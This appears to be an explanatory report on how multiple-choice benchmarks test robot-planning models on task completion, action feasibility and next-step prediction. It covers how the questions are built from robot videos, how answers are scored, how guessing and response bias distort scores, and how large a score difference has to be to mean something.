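# Multiple-choice tests of embodied reasoning in robotics: task completion, action affordance and the next action

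## What embodied agents are and the three questions asked of them

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. In a multiple-choice test of embodied reasoning, the AI model that runs such an agent receives a video of a robot or a person at work, a question about the video and a short list of answers, one of which counts as correct. This report covers three kinds of question: whether the robot finished its task, whether a given action is possible in the situation shown, and which action should come next.

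Parada (2026) points out in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still repeat a narrow sequence that an engineer programmed, or follow the hands of a remote operator. A robot that only replays a sequence does not need to judge whether the sequence worked. The three questions matter once a general-purpose model receives an instruction in ordinary language and has to decide how to carry it out.

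### A model that plans and a policy that moves

This work is split between two types of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, it can answer the question "Is the fridge open?" about a photograph of a kitchen. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes images and an instruction, but it outputs robot movements. Engineers usually build a VLA on top of a VLM. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a VLA made by adding recordings of robot actions to the training of Gemini 2.0, Google DeepMind's general model. Roboticists use the word "policy" for any program that turns what a robot senses into what it does, so a VLA is one kind of policy.

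A single VLA can follow a short instruction, but for longer jobs developers often add a VLM to direct it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a pair of models that worked this way. In one example, a robot is told to sort rubbish into compost, recycling and trash according to local rules. The VLM looks up the rules, matches them to the objects on the table and decides the order of work, and the VLA moves the arms.

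In the July 2026 version of the pair, the VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, receives the user's request, observes the room and works out the steps. Developers register the VLA as a tool that the VLM can call, and the VLM then "hands off motor execution" to it (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). While the robot moves, the VLM keeps receiving video, tracks progress and issues the next call. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, lists text as the model's only output. The model therefore affects the robot's behaviour only through written words and tool calls, which partly explains why researchers think a written exam can reveal something about it.

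The arrangement is now common. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview from November 2026, lists more than a dozen families of models that aim to supply the slower, deliberate layer above a robot's fast controller. It treats each as a candidate whose value developers still have to show in a complete robot system. The lower layer is also changing quickly. In the same month, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer VLA, less than four months after its predecessor.

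The upper layer needs embodied reasoning, which is reasoning about a physical scene to act in it or to judge action in it.

### Where a robot needs each answer

After its arm stops moving, a robot can go on to the next step, try again, or stop and report that it is finished. The choice depends on whether the last step worked, which is why Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, call success detection the engine of autonomy. If the model reports success when the gripper closed on air, the robot carries on as if it were holding a cup. If the model reports failure when the step worked, the robot repeats it, which is harmless when closing a drawer but not when filling a glass. Hansen and Xu give tightening a light bulb and tying a trash bag as examples of steps whose completion is hard to detect. Detection is also harder when objects hide one another, the light is poor or the instruction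 is vague, and a robot with one camera overhead and another on its wrist has to combine two partial views.

Before starting a step, a robot needs to know whether the step is possible. A system that detects an impossible step can refuse it, ask a person or look for another route. Earlier planning methods already relied on this judgement. SayCan, a Google method from 2022, paired a language model that could not see with a separate visual check that scored how feasible each proposed step was in the current scene. Without that check, a language model may well propose fetching a sponge in a room that has none. Developers now treat this judgement as a safety issue. ASIMOV-Agentic, a test that Parada introduced in July 2026, measures, among other things, whether the planning model can predict that a task is impossible and whether it asks for human help when it is uncertain.

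The planner's main job is to choose the next step, which depends on what has already happened. *RoboPlan*, an anonymous 2023 draft of the dataset described below, gives the example of bringing a bottle of water to somebody's desk. At the start, the right next step is to open the fridge. Once the fridge is open and the bottle is on the table, the right next step is to close the fridge. A model that considers only the goal will get one of these wrong, because the goal is the same in both cases. In a working robot, the planner therefore needs the other two judgements, what is finished and what is possible, to choose the next step well.

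### RoboVQA: questions from labelled recordings

Researchers had trained programs to detect success and feasibility for years, usually for a small set of tasks. In November 2023 a Google DeepMind team widened the range considerably. Sermanet, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *RoboVQA*, released a large collection of videos with questions and answers about them. (VQA stands for visual question answering, the general name for answering questions about images or video.)

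The team began with requests from people in three office buildings, such as refilling a water cup, wiping up a spill or putting the highlighters back in the pen holder. An operator carried out some requests by steering a robot remotely, and a person did others with one arm or a hand-held grasping tool. Each recorded attempt at a task is called an episode. Crowd workers then watched the episodes, marked where each step began and ended, and wrote a short instruction for each step. A segment cut from an episode is called a clip.

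The result was 238 hours of video, with 5,246 episodes and 92,948 labelled steps. An episode lasts a little under three minutes on average and a step about 14 seconds. People performed slightly more than half of the episodes, but robots worked so much more slowly that they account for 185 of the 238 hours. A model tested on this material therefore sometimes judges a robot gripper and sometimes a human hand.

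Software generated 829,502 pairs of video and text from the labels, without further labelling, by placing standard questions before or after each marked step. The paper gives the number of question types as both ten and eight, but *RoboPlan* lists eight and gives the wording. The success question is a named step followed by "satisfied?", and the affordance question is a named step followed by "possible right now?". The planning question is the goal followed by "immediate next step?". The rest are variations, such as what just happened, what is likely to happen next, or all the steps that remain.

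Success questions and the affordance questions that named a step took a yes or no answer. All other questions took free text, which was laborious to mark because a simple program couldn't reliably recognise that "Put the cup in the sink" and "place cup in basin" may both be right. Sermanet and colleagues compared each answer with a database of answers that people had already marked. If an answer was new, a human rater watched the same clip and marked it correct or incorrect. They therefore kept the validation and test sets to about 1,000 questions each, drawn from 50 episodes each, although the full collection had more than 800,000 pairs.

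At this stage the robots made little use of the answers. Sermanet and colleagues ran planning models through whole errands, with a person correcting wrong steps, but they note that the robot in the demonstration on their project page used only the planning answers. They suggest that a robot could check its own work by asking the success question and retrying until the answer is yes. Three years later, Gemini Robotics ER 2 works in much the same way.

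### Cosmos-Reason1: names for the three abilities

Two large companies published multiple-choice tests of embodied reasoning in March 2025. Google DeepMind's test, ERQA, appeared in *Gemini Robotics* and has 400 hand-labelled questions about still images. It covers pointing, trajectories, spatial relations and the state of objects, among other topics, and does not single out the three questions of this report.

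The other came from the chip company NVIDIA and supplied the vocabulary. NVIDIA describes Cosmos-Reason1 as a suite of models, ontologies and benchmarks. An ontology here is an organised list of what a model ought to be able to do. One list covers physical common sense, meaning general knowledge of space, time and physics. The other covers embodied reasoning, which *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) divides into four capabilities that apply to people and animals as well as to robots and vehicles.

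Processing complex sensory inputs means extracting what matters from raw and often ambiguous footage. Predicting action effects means anticipating what a movement will do to the objects around it. Respecting physical constraints means planning only what bodies, objects and forces allow. Learning from interactions means updating behaviour based on the results of earlier actions.

NVIDIA's three question types represent the first three of these capabilities. The team left learning from interactions for future work. A test on recordings would struggle to measure this capability because the model's answers can't change what happens in the video, so the model never sees the consequences of its mistakes and has no occasion to correct them. Testing it takes a robot or simulator that carries out what the model proposes.

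For the capabilities it did test, *Cosmos-Reason1* defines three abilities, in substance as follows:

- Task-completion verification is the ability to determine whether a task or subtask was successfully completed.
- Action affordance is the ability to assess whether a specific action, or progress toward a specific goal, is possible.
- Next plausible action prediction is the ability to identify the most plausible next action or subtask toward a stated goal.

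A completion question can be about a whole task or one part of it, and the two can have different answers for the same video. Affordance here is broader than RoboVQA's "possible right now?" because it also covers progress toward a goal. A robot may be able to move its arm but unable to get any closer to completing its task. Elsewhere in robotics, affordance often has a narrower meaning, the part of an object that one can grasp, such as the handle of a mug. In questions about the next action, the word "plausible" allows for several reasonable next steps, and the correct answer is the most likely of the options given.

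A score on one question type does not cleanly measure one capability. Verifying completion depends heavily on perception, judging affordance depends heavily on understanding constraints, and choosing the next action requires some idea of what each action would do. But a model cannot tell that a drawer is blocked without seeing the box in front of it, so a wrong answer about affordance may be a perception failure.

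NVIDIA's benchmark based on this scheme has 610 questions about 600 videos. It draws on six sources, including driving footage, recordings of robot failures and RoboVQA itself. The main change from RoboVQA is that the model picks its answer from a list, so a program can mark the answers, and human judgement moves from marking answers to writing questions.

### One scene, three questions

*Cosmos-Reason1* uses the example of watering a plant to distinguish three levels of detail. The goal is the whole task of watering the plant. A subtask is a step toward the goal, such as picking up the watering can or tipping it over the pot. An action is a single movement, such as moving the arm left or closing the gripper.

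Suppose a clip shows a robot arm at a table. The arm grips a watering can, lifts it and carries it to the left until the spout is over the soil. The clip ends before any water comes out.

A question about whether a robot completed its task has no right answer unless it specifies whether the task is the overall goal or a single step. If a few seconds of video show a robot picking up a watering can but not watering the plant, a model should answer yes if the task is to pick up the can and no if the task is to water the plant.

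A model should probably answer yes if asked whether the robot can now pour water on the plant, because the watering can is in the gripper and the spout is in position. However, the clip may not show whether there is any water in it. It is harder to answer whether the robot can pick up the watering can, since the robot is already holding it. Strictly, the answer is no, but a careless question writer might count it as yes because the robot has just shown that it can.

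When the goal is to water the plant and the question is what comes next, the model should choose to tip the can rather than put it down or carry it further left. But "tip the can" is a subtask, and "rotate the wrist downward" is an action that does the same thing, so both are correct if both are listed.

The answer also depends on the goal, which the picture does not show. According to Parada, Google DeepMind instructed a humanoid robot in July 2026 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. If the arm in the clip had received that instruction, the correct next step would be to carry the can to the shelf, not to tip it.

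## How a robot recording becomes a multiple-choice question

To turn a recording into a test question, someone chooses the recording, decides which seconds of it to show, determines the right answer, and writes the question and the wrong answers. A person then checks the result, and developers keep the recording out of the training data of any model that will take the test. A mistake at any of these steps can make a model's score too high or too low.

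The Cosmos-Reason1 benchmark is a useful example because its questions are public, though they are spread over two releases. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1-Benchmark* has folders for five of the six sources, all but driving. The driving questions are in *physical ai bench understanding*, the data for a broader test of video models that Zhou, Huang and colleagues introduced in *PAI-Bench* (2025). *PAI-Bench* also has 610 embodied reasoning questions from the same six sources, but it lists 601 videos where NVIDIA's paper lists 600. The *Cosmos-Reason1 Benchmark Mirror*, a third party's copy of NVIDIA's release, supports the higher figure because it has 501 clips without the driving footage, which adds another 100.

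### Choosing the recordings

Five of the sources are research collections that already existed, and NVIDIA recorded the driving footage itself. Each contributes about 100 questions.

| Source | What the recordings show | Questions / clips | Main question types | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | One robot arm moving small objects, often in toy kitchens | 100 / 100 | Next action | Four at most |
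| RoboVQA | Robots and people doing errands in offices | 110 / 101 | Completion, affordance | Yes or no |
| RoboFail | Robots failing at household tasks | 100 / 100 | Completion, affordance | Four at most |
| AgiBot | Two-armed robots doing longer jobs | 100 / 100 | Next subtask | Four at most |
| HoloAssist | People doing manual tasks, filmed from a headset | 100 / 100 | Next subtask | Four at most |
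| Driving | The road as seen from a car | 100 / 100 | All three | Four, or yes or no |

The data file has slots only for options A to D, so random guessing scores between 25% and 50% on any subset, depending on how many options its questions offer. The release has 82 driving questions. The 56 about the car's next action offer four options and the other 26 offer only yes and no, so the chance level across all 82 is about 33%. Of the yes/no questions, 17 are about whether the car has finished a manoeuvre or stayed in its lane, and nine are about whether a manoeuvre is possible.

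The source of the recordings also limits which answers are available. Most robot datasets are made to train robots, so their makers keep good demonstrations and tend to discard failed ones. To write a completion question with the answer "no", a question writer then has to ask about a step the robot has not reached yet or one from another recording. Neither resembles the failure that matters most in practice, in which the robot attempts the right action and fails; RoboFail includes such attempts.

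### Cutting the clip and settling the answer

Where to cut the recording depends on the question. The clip for a completion question has to show the end of the attempt, including the gripper's release, because an object can tip over afterward. The clip for a next-action question has to stop before that action begins. If a driving clip runs half a second too long, the car is already turning and the model only has to describe what it sees. If the clip stops too early, even an expert would have to guess.

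Cutting is much easier when annotations mark the start and end of each step. *Robix* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance paper about a planning model for robots, describes this process for AgiBot and for ByteDance's own recordings. Human annotators divide each demonstration into clips, one for each simple instruction, such as "put the tissue into the trash bin". A next-step question then needs no further labeling. The question writer shows the recording up to the end of one step, and the next step on the list is the correct answer.

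This method assumes that the robot's next action in the recording was the correct one. That is reasonable when a skilled operator demonstrates a task with one sensible order of steps. It is less reasonable for driving, because a car that turns right at a junction could often have turned left, and only the driver knew the destination. The question writers at NVIDIA partly allowed for this by asking for the "most likely" action.

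The model also receives less information than a person watching the clip. NVIDIA's *cosmos-reason1-7b*, the description that accompanies the released model, recommends an input rate of four frames per second. At that rate, a 14-second clip becomes 56 still images, and a grasp that slips and recovers between two of them does not appear in either. The model may be unable to answer a question that depends on such an event, even if the answer key is correct.

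Zhou and colleagues write that people annotated the 610 questions and answers by hand, while NVIDIA lists a mixture of human and automated labelling for all six sources. Both are probably right, since the collections came with their own annotations and people turned these into questions. Spelling mistakes in the driving data, such as "chaneg to right lane", suggest that somebody typed at least some of the options.

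### Wording the question

NVIDIA's first safeguard was to use the same question templates, which are fixed sentences with a gap for the details, across its sources. The original collections describe their contents in different styles. If the questions kept those styles, a difference in scores between AgiBot and HoloAssist might come from the wording instead of the footage, and a model trained on one collection might recognise its phrasing.

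In the driving data, the safeguard works for the next-action questions but not for all the possibility questions. All 56 next-action questions use the same sentence, which ends "what is the most likely immediate action it will take next?" Some possibility questions are about whether the car can turn right, and others are about whether it can turn right "in the next immediate action", which is a stricter condition. Of eight such questions, the four with the longer wording all have "no" as the correct answer, while the four with the shorter wording have two "yes" and two "no". With so few questions, that may be chance, but a model could learn to answer from a pattern like this without using the visual input.

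The second safeguard was to keep the options at one level of detail. In the watering-can example, "tip the can" and "rotate the wrist downward" were both correct because they were at different levels. This overlap mostly disappears when all the options are subtasks or all are actions, but two labels at the same level can still cover the same movement. In both driving questions with the key "merge lane", one wrong option is "change to left lane", and a car that merges to the left does both.

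### Writing the wrong options

The wrong options, or distractors, determine how hard a question is. For example, a model may be asked what a robot holding a mug should do next, where the right answer is "put the mug on the shelf". The question is easy if the distractors are "paint the wall" and "close the car door". It is much harder if they are "rinse the mug" and "put the mug in the cupboard", because the model must then use the clip to tell whether the robot has already rinsed the mug and where it put the other mugs.

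A good distractor is the answer that a particular mistake would lead to. In one question from *ERQA-Plus*, a benchmark of still images (Yang and Fernando, June 2026), a robot faces the camera, with a can on the left of the picture and a cup on the far right. The model must choose the object closest to the robot's left side. The cup is correct because the robot's left is the viewer's right. A model that forgets to take the robot's point of view would choose the can, and three models did. Developers can use a wrong answer like this to identify the model's mistake.

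A distractor is weak if it represents a mistake that nobody would make. One question in *erqa plus*, the released data for the same benchmark, asks what a robot arm is doing. The correct answer is "picking up the can", and the wrong options are moving the tray, pouring liquid and writing on the table. Moving the tray is a reasonable distractor because there is a tray in the picture. But a model that can see the arm reaching for a can is unlikely to choose writing on the table, so the question effectively has three options.

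Question writers can take distractors from several places. The easiest is a fixed list, and the driving questions use one that includes turns, lane changes, overtaking, reversing and waiting. The list guarantees options of similar form, but some of its entries are seldom right. Of the 56 four-option questions, 29 offer "drive straight", and it is the key in only two of them. "Turn left" or "turn right" is the key in 41 of the 56. The writers presumably picked moments when the car was about to do something interesting, which makes going straight a poor distractor. The position of the key is a much weaker clue, since the key is A 14 times, B 14 times, C 16 times and D 12 times.

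When a robot is doing a longer job, the other steps in the same recording make better wrong answers. They involve objects that are in the room, the annotators worded them in the same style as the right answer, and each would be correct if the clip ended at a different moment. Steps from other recordings are easier to collect in bulk, but they are usually easier to reject because they mention objects that are missing from the scene.

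A distractor can also be too close to the truth. The closer it comes, the more likely it is to be a correct answer as well, and software that copies steps out of an annotation list can't detect this. NVIDIA's third safeguard, the most expensive of the three and the hardest to do without, was therefore manual refinement: people checked and corrected the options so that each question had one defensible answer.

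### Checking by hand and holding recordings back

Hand checking often means throwing questions away. For the other half of their test, on physical common sense, Zhou and colleagues collected more than 1,000 videos and wrote 5,737 questions, but kept only 604 after manual review, about one in ten. The 610 embodied reasoning questions went through a different process, so this ratio doesn't apply to them, but it gives an idea of how many first drafts fail a close review.

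The last step is to keep every episode used in the test entirely out of the training data. If a developer tests on one clip of a table-clearing episode and trains on the rest, the training data contain the same table and the same cup. Worse, they contain the seconds right after the test clip ends, which show the answer to a next-step question.

Five of the six sources supplied both training and test material for NVIDIA's own model. NVIDIA lists 1.14 million training examples from RoboVQA, 273,000 from HoloAssist, 258,000 from BridgeData V2, 38,900 from AgiBot and 24,700 from driving data. A smaller second stage of training, which rewarded the model for right answers, used another 200 to 252 questions from each of the five. NVIDIA kept the sixth source, RoboFail, out of both stages to measure how well the model handles a new kind of material. The model's RoboVQA score doesn't measure this,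 because RoboVQA was part of its training.

A benchmark's makers can keep its recordings out of their own training data but not out of other developers'. ByteDance trained Robix on more than five million examples of the same three question types, from seven public collections. Four of those collections (AgiBot, BridgeData V2, RoboVQA and HoloAssist) are also sources of NVIDIA's benchmark. The same episodes don't necessarily appear in both the training data and the benchmark, so a developer who wants a fair score has to compare individual episodes, not just dataset names.

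### Four other ways to build the test

NVIDIA's design depends on existing annotations and on people to fix the answer options. Other teams have divided the work between people and models differently, mostly to get more questions for the same effort.

ERQA, Google DeepMind's set of 400 hand-labelled questions about still images, is the most traditional of these tests. In 28% of the questions the model receives more than one image, so it may have to match two camera views or compare a scene before and after. Without video, the difficulty has to come from the images and the answer options. One question is about whether a plate is in a rack and which way round it is. Two of the options place the plate in the rack, one horizontally and one vertically, so a model that recognises only that the plate is in the rack still has to choose between them.

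Fang and colleagues built a test called Agibot-ER from the AgiBot recordings, using the same three abilities that NVIDIA defined. It has three parts, with 97, 120 and 381 items, so one question in the smallest part is worth about one percentage point. A model wrote the distractors and people checked them. This division of labour makes sense because a language model can quickly produce ten wrong next steps, and a person can spot one that is accidentally right faster than she could write ten herself. The drawback is that the test covers only the mistakes a model finds plausible enough to write as distractors, and the models being tested may make others.

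ERIQ (Embodied Reasoning Intelligence Quotient) has 6,052 items in 15 subtasks, so the average subtask has about 400 items, as many as the whole of ERQA. With this many items per subtask, a developer can see, for example, that a model recognises objects well but misjudges errors, which a single overall score would hide. No team can write 6,000 questions as carefully as the 400 in ERQA were written, so a large benchmark depends more on its templates and annotations being right.

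ERQA-Plus is the most automated. It has 1,766 questions about 711 images, 630 of which come from ERQA itself. Yang and Fernando use three AI agents in a loop. The first, the generator, is OpenAI's GPT-4o. It receives one or more images and a list of 12 reasoning types, such as spatial reasoning, procedural reasoning (the order of steps and whether a task is complete) and path planning. It writes two to five questions, each with four options, an answer key and a short justification. It must not describe the images in its questions, because a model could then answer from the text alone.

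The second agent, the judge, is Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It receives the images, question, options and answer key, then gives a score from 0 to 10 with a list of problems. A score of 9 or 10 means the question is clear, correct and grounded in the image, while a 3 or 4 means it has a major fault, such as a wrong answer key. The third agent, the reviser, is GPT-4o again. It rewrites the faulty question using the judge's comments and sends the new version back to the judge.

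In one published example, GPT-4o wrote a question about which block was furthest from the robot arm, with red as the key. Gemini 3 Pro scored it 3 because a white block was plainly further away. The reviser changed the question to which block was closest to the bottom-left corner of the platform, with white as the key, and the score rose to 10. The new key is right, but the question is easier because it mostly requires finding a corner of the platform instead of judging distance from the robot. A judge that rewards clear and unambiguous questions may make a whole benchmark easier in this way.

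The reviser can't fix other faults, because it can change only the words. In one case, four images of a robot pouring candies were in the wrong order after a person intervened. GPT-4o first wrote a question about what happened to the candies over time, then one about their final state, then one about their initial state. Gemini 3 Pro gave each version a 3. Somebody had to go back and correct the order of the images.

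The judge is also lenient at times. One question is about the right sequence for building a structure of cubes, cylinders, spheres and cones. Gemini 3 Pro identified two of the four options as physically possible but still gave the question 8 out of 10. On Yang and Fernando's scale, an 8 means a good question with a minor flaw, but having two right answers is a serious flaw.

To test the judge, Yang and Fernando had people score 300 of the questions on the same scale. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same score as the people 68% of the time, and the correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking good and bad questions. The average gap was 2.38 points. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had a correlation of only 0.18 but a slightly smaller average gap, 2.28 points, because it gave nearly everything a middling score. Yang and Fernando conclude that neither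 model is good enough to judge questions alone. People scored only about one question in six, so most of the benchmark depends on the judge's scores. That is a reason to read a sample of the questions before relying on a benchmark result, and to prefer the hand-labelled ERQA when a difference of a few points matters.

### One item from start to finish

Suppose a two-minute recording shows a robot clearing a table, and annotators have divided the recording into five steps. The robot picks up a cup, puts it in the sink, picks up a used tissue, puts it in the trash bin and wipes the table with a sponge.

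The question writer wants to test next plausible action prediction. She cuts the clip from the beginning of the recording to the moment when the gripper lifts the tissue off the table. Another second would show the arm swinging toward the bin. The key is the fourth step on the list, and the template supplies the wording:

*The robot's goal is to clear the table. What is its most plausible next subtask?*

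- A. Put the cup in the sink
- B. Put the tissue in the trash bin
- C. Pick up the tissue
- D. Put the banana in the fruit bowl

The key is B. Option A is a good distractor because it is a real step of this job, is described at the same level of detail as the key, and would have been correct thirty seconds earlier. A model that identifies the goal but loses track of progress is likely to choose it. If the sink is out of view by the end of the clip, a model must have followed the clip from the start to rule out A. Option C is a similar distractor for a model that recognizes the tissue but misses that the gripper is already holding it.

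Option D is a bad distractor. It came from a different recording, and this table has no banana or fruit bowl. A model can rule it out from any single frame, without knowing what the robot has done or in what order. Guessing among the other three options then gives the model a 33% chance of being right instead of 25%. If A and C had also come from other recordings, the model would only have had to recognise a tissue to answer correctly, and the question would have tested object recognition instead of planning.

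The writer can replace D with the last step on the list, "wipe the table with the sponge". This fits the scene but is wrong as the next action, because the robot has to get rid of the tissue first. The option has to mention the sponge because a robot holding a tissue could reasonably use it to wipe the table, so "wipe the table" alone would be a second right answer. Software that copied a shortened label from the annotations would miss this problem, but a person reading the four options beside the clip would probably catch it.

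## How answers are scored and how large a difference has to be

A program finds the letter in the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the number of matches divided by the number of questions.

Designers like this method because it is easy to run and gives repeatable scores. According to NVIDIA's *Reason1 Evaluation Guide*, a user only has to put the names of a dataset and a model in a short settings file and run a script that NVIDIA supplies. Two laboratories that run the same replies through the same script get the same score. This is not guaranteed for free-text answers. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a newer family of models, used a small language model to mark six types of free-form answer in a test on operating-room videos, and a different marker might have given different scores. Easy marking also let NVIDIA use multiple-choice questions as a training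 reward.

Letter matching can also score answers wrongly. If a model replies "Not A, because the cup is already in the sink, so B", a program that takes the first letter it finds records A. *Cosmos-Reason1* gives an example of a model that answers "none" instead of choosing an option. Letter matching counts that as wrong, even if none of the options was any good.

Replies that the scoring program can't read can push a score below what guessing would earn. *RoboInter* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its questions from more than 230,000 annotated robot recordings. One type shows four pictures of a gripper and asks which has the right grasp, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 10.9%. Either the program couldn't read many of its replies, or the model repeatedly chose one sort of wrong picture. A developer would have to read the replies to find out which.

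### What a guess is worth

Random guessing on a question with k options and one correct answer scores 1/k on average, so chance is 50% on NVIDIA's two-option questions and 25% on its four-option questions. The table below gives the percentages of correct answers that NVIDIA published in March 2025, before a reward-based training stage raised the smaller model's scores further.

| Subset | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Nemotron-H-56B | Cosmos-Reason1-7B | Cosmos-Reason1-56B | *Random guessing* |
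|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 25.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 58.8 | 65.0 | *25* |
| RoboVQA | 78.2 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 80.0 | *50* |
| AgiBot | 29.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 47.6 | *25* |
| HoloAssist | 44.0 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | *25* |
| Driving | 37.0 | 46.0 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 55.6 | 65.8 | *33* |
| RoboFail | 67.0 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 66.2 | *25–50* |
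| Average | 46.7 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 53.5 | 61.8 | 63.7 | *30–35* |

These models date from early 2025. The first three are general models from Google and OpenAI. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an open model from Alibaba, and Nemotron-H-56B is from NVIDIA. NVIDIA made the smaller Cosmos-Reason1 model by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the larger one by further training Nemotron-H-56B.

The last column gives the score expected from random guessing, which this report, not NVIDIA, calculated from the number of options, assuming four per question in BridgeData V2, AgiBot and HoloAssist. NVIDIA did include a row for random guessing in the same project's table for an intuitive physics test. Guessing averages 41.7% on that test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 43.0%. Without that row, readers could mistake the model's score for weak ability rather than almost none. In the embodied reasoning table, the same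 model scored 25.0% on BridgeData V2, exactly the score expected from guessing among four options.

A common correction puts scores with different chance levels on one scale. If p is the score and c is the chance level, then

guess-corrected score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The formula assumes that a test-taker knows the answer to a fraction s of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected score is then p = s + (1 − s)c, and solving for s gives the corrected score, which ranges from 0 on average for pure guessing to 1 for a perfect paper.

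OpenAI's o1 scored 80% on RoboVQA, where the answers are yes or no, and 44% on AgiBot, where there are four options. Corrected for guessing, these scores become (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 60% and (0.44 − 0.25)/0.75 = 25%. The 80% is therefore only three-fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Correction can also reverse the order of two scores. GPT-4o scores higher on RoboVQA (71.8%) than on HoloAssist (65.0%) before correction, but its corrected scores are 44% and 53%.

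NVIDIA's average is the plain mean of the six subsets, so it combines scores on different scales. Ten more points on either RoboVQA or AgiBot raises the average by 1.7 points, but after correction for guessing, those ten points become 20 on RoboVQA and 13 on AgiBot.

The correction assumes blind guessing, but real models rule out weak distractors and then guess among the remaining options. They may also favor certain kinds of answers. In the driving questions, where the correct answer is usually a turn, a model that tended to choose turns would beat 25% without any help from the video. A corrected score therefore probably overstates how much a model worked out from the clip.

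### Models that always give the same answer

The correction has a worse problem on yes/no questions because it assumes that a guesser says "yes" half the time. If 70 of 100 clips show a successful attempt, a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%. The correction turns this into 40%, although the model may have ignored every clip.

Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures. A model that always answers "yes" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the mix of clips.

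*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) uses balanced accuracy to score models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources, because the share of failures varies between sources. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, answered "failure" to almost everything. It therefore got everything right on a source made up entirely of failures, but its balanced accuracy on the 13 others was between 0.50 and 0.55.

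Response bias is the tendency to give the same answer whatever the evidence shows. RoboInter's questions about success reveal bias both toward yes and toward no. Each question names a step and asks whether the robot completed it, with an instruction to reply strictly yes or no. The question uses one of ten wordings, which are the same whether the correct answer is yes or no, so the wording gives no clue. Li and colleagues report results separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. The last column below is the mean of the other two.

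| Model | Key is "yes" | Key is "no" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain 2.0 7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 3B | 98.4 | 2.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.4 | 96.7 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.3 | 55.0 | 52.7 |
| RoboInter-Qwen-7B | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.1 |

RoboBrain 2.0 7B, a model trained for robotics, answered "yes" every time. Of the two general models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B nearly always answered "no", while InternVL3-8B divided its answers more evenly but was right about half the time. Only the remaining model, which Li and colleagues trained on questions of the same kind, could tell the two groups apart.

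A single accuracy figure would have hidden most of this. In the whole RoboInter collection, the correct answer to 58% of the success questions is "no". On that mix, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would score 61% and RoboBrain 2.0 7B 42%. If 58% of the correct answers were "yes" instead, Qwen would score 47% and RoboBrain 58%. Neither result would be much evidence of which model understands the recordings. Li and colleagues' summary figures for yes/no planning questions, which also cover questions about whether a step is possible, are 60.5% for Qwen and 46.4% for RoboBrain.

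The direction of the bias matters to anyone who wants to use the model. A robot supervised by RoboBrain 2.0 7B would never retry a failed step, and one supervised by Qwen2.5-VL-7B would keep repeating steps that had worked. The detectors in FailBench were generally biased toward "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. Printing the two accuracies side by side shows the bias and takes one more column.

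With four options, the equivalent bias is toward one letter, and designers can guard against it by spreading the correct answers evenly across the letters. In NVIDIA's four-option driving questions, always answering C, the most common correct answer, would score only 29%. Balanced accuracy also works with more than two categories. In one of the driving tests in *Cosmos 3*, a model sorts 300 videos into collisions, near collisions and uneventful drives, 100 of each, and its score is the mean of the three accuracies. Two of the small models scored exactly 33.3%, the same as always naming one category.

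Scores from different sources can be combined as a macro average, which gives every source the same weight, or as a micro average, which pools all the questions so that large sources count for more. The choice hardly matters for NVIDIA's benchmark, where the subsets are nearly the same size and o1's two averages are 54.5% and 54.9%. In FailBench, where the sources range from 30 recordings to 300, it changes which model ranks first. Google's Gemini 3 Flash leads the macro average with 0.77, against 0.75 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model also from Google. Gemma leads the micro average, 0.76 to 0.74.

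### The margin around a score

A test is a sample. The question writers at NVIDIA could have picked 100 other moments from the same recordings, and every model would then have scored a little differently. The usual 95% interval estimates how much:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 60% on 100 questions, p(1 − p) is 0.24. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives 0.049, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.096, so the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. On all 610 questions, the same score has a margin of about four points. Because of the square root, halving the margin requires four times as many questions, and a margin of two points at this score requires about 2,300.

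The formula assumes that the questions are independent. RoboVQA's 110 questions come from 101 clips, so some share a clip, and a model that misreads one clip may get two questions wrong. The true margin is then slightly wider. The formula also gives a margin that is far too small for scores near 0% or 100%, where statisticians use other methods, such as Wilson's interval.

Running a model several times doesn't solve the problem. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same questions can give a different score. NVIDIA ran its own models five times and averaged the results. It ran the competing models without extra training, through their makers' online services or from released copies. A single run over 100 questions can only produce a whole percentage. The three models from Google and OpenAI, along with Nemotron-H-56B, have whole percentages on all five 100-question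 subsets, which suggests one run each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 40.4% on AgiBot and 57.6% on RoboFail, so NVIDIA almost certainly averaged several runs for it.

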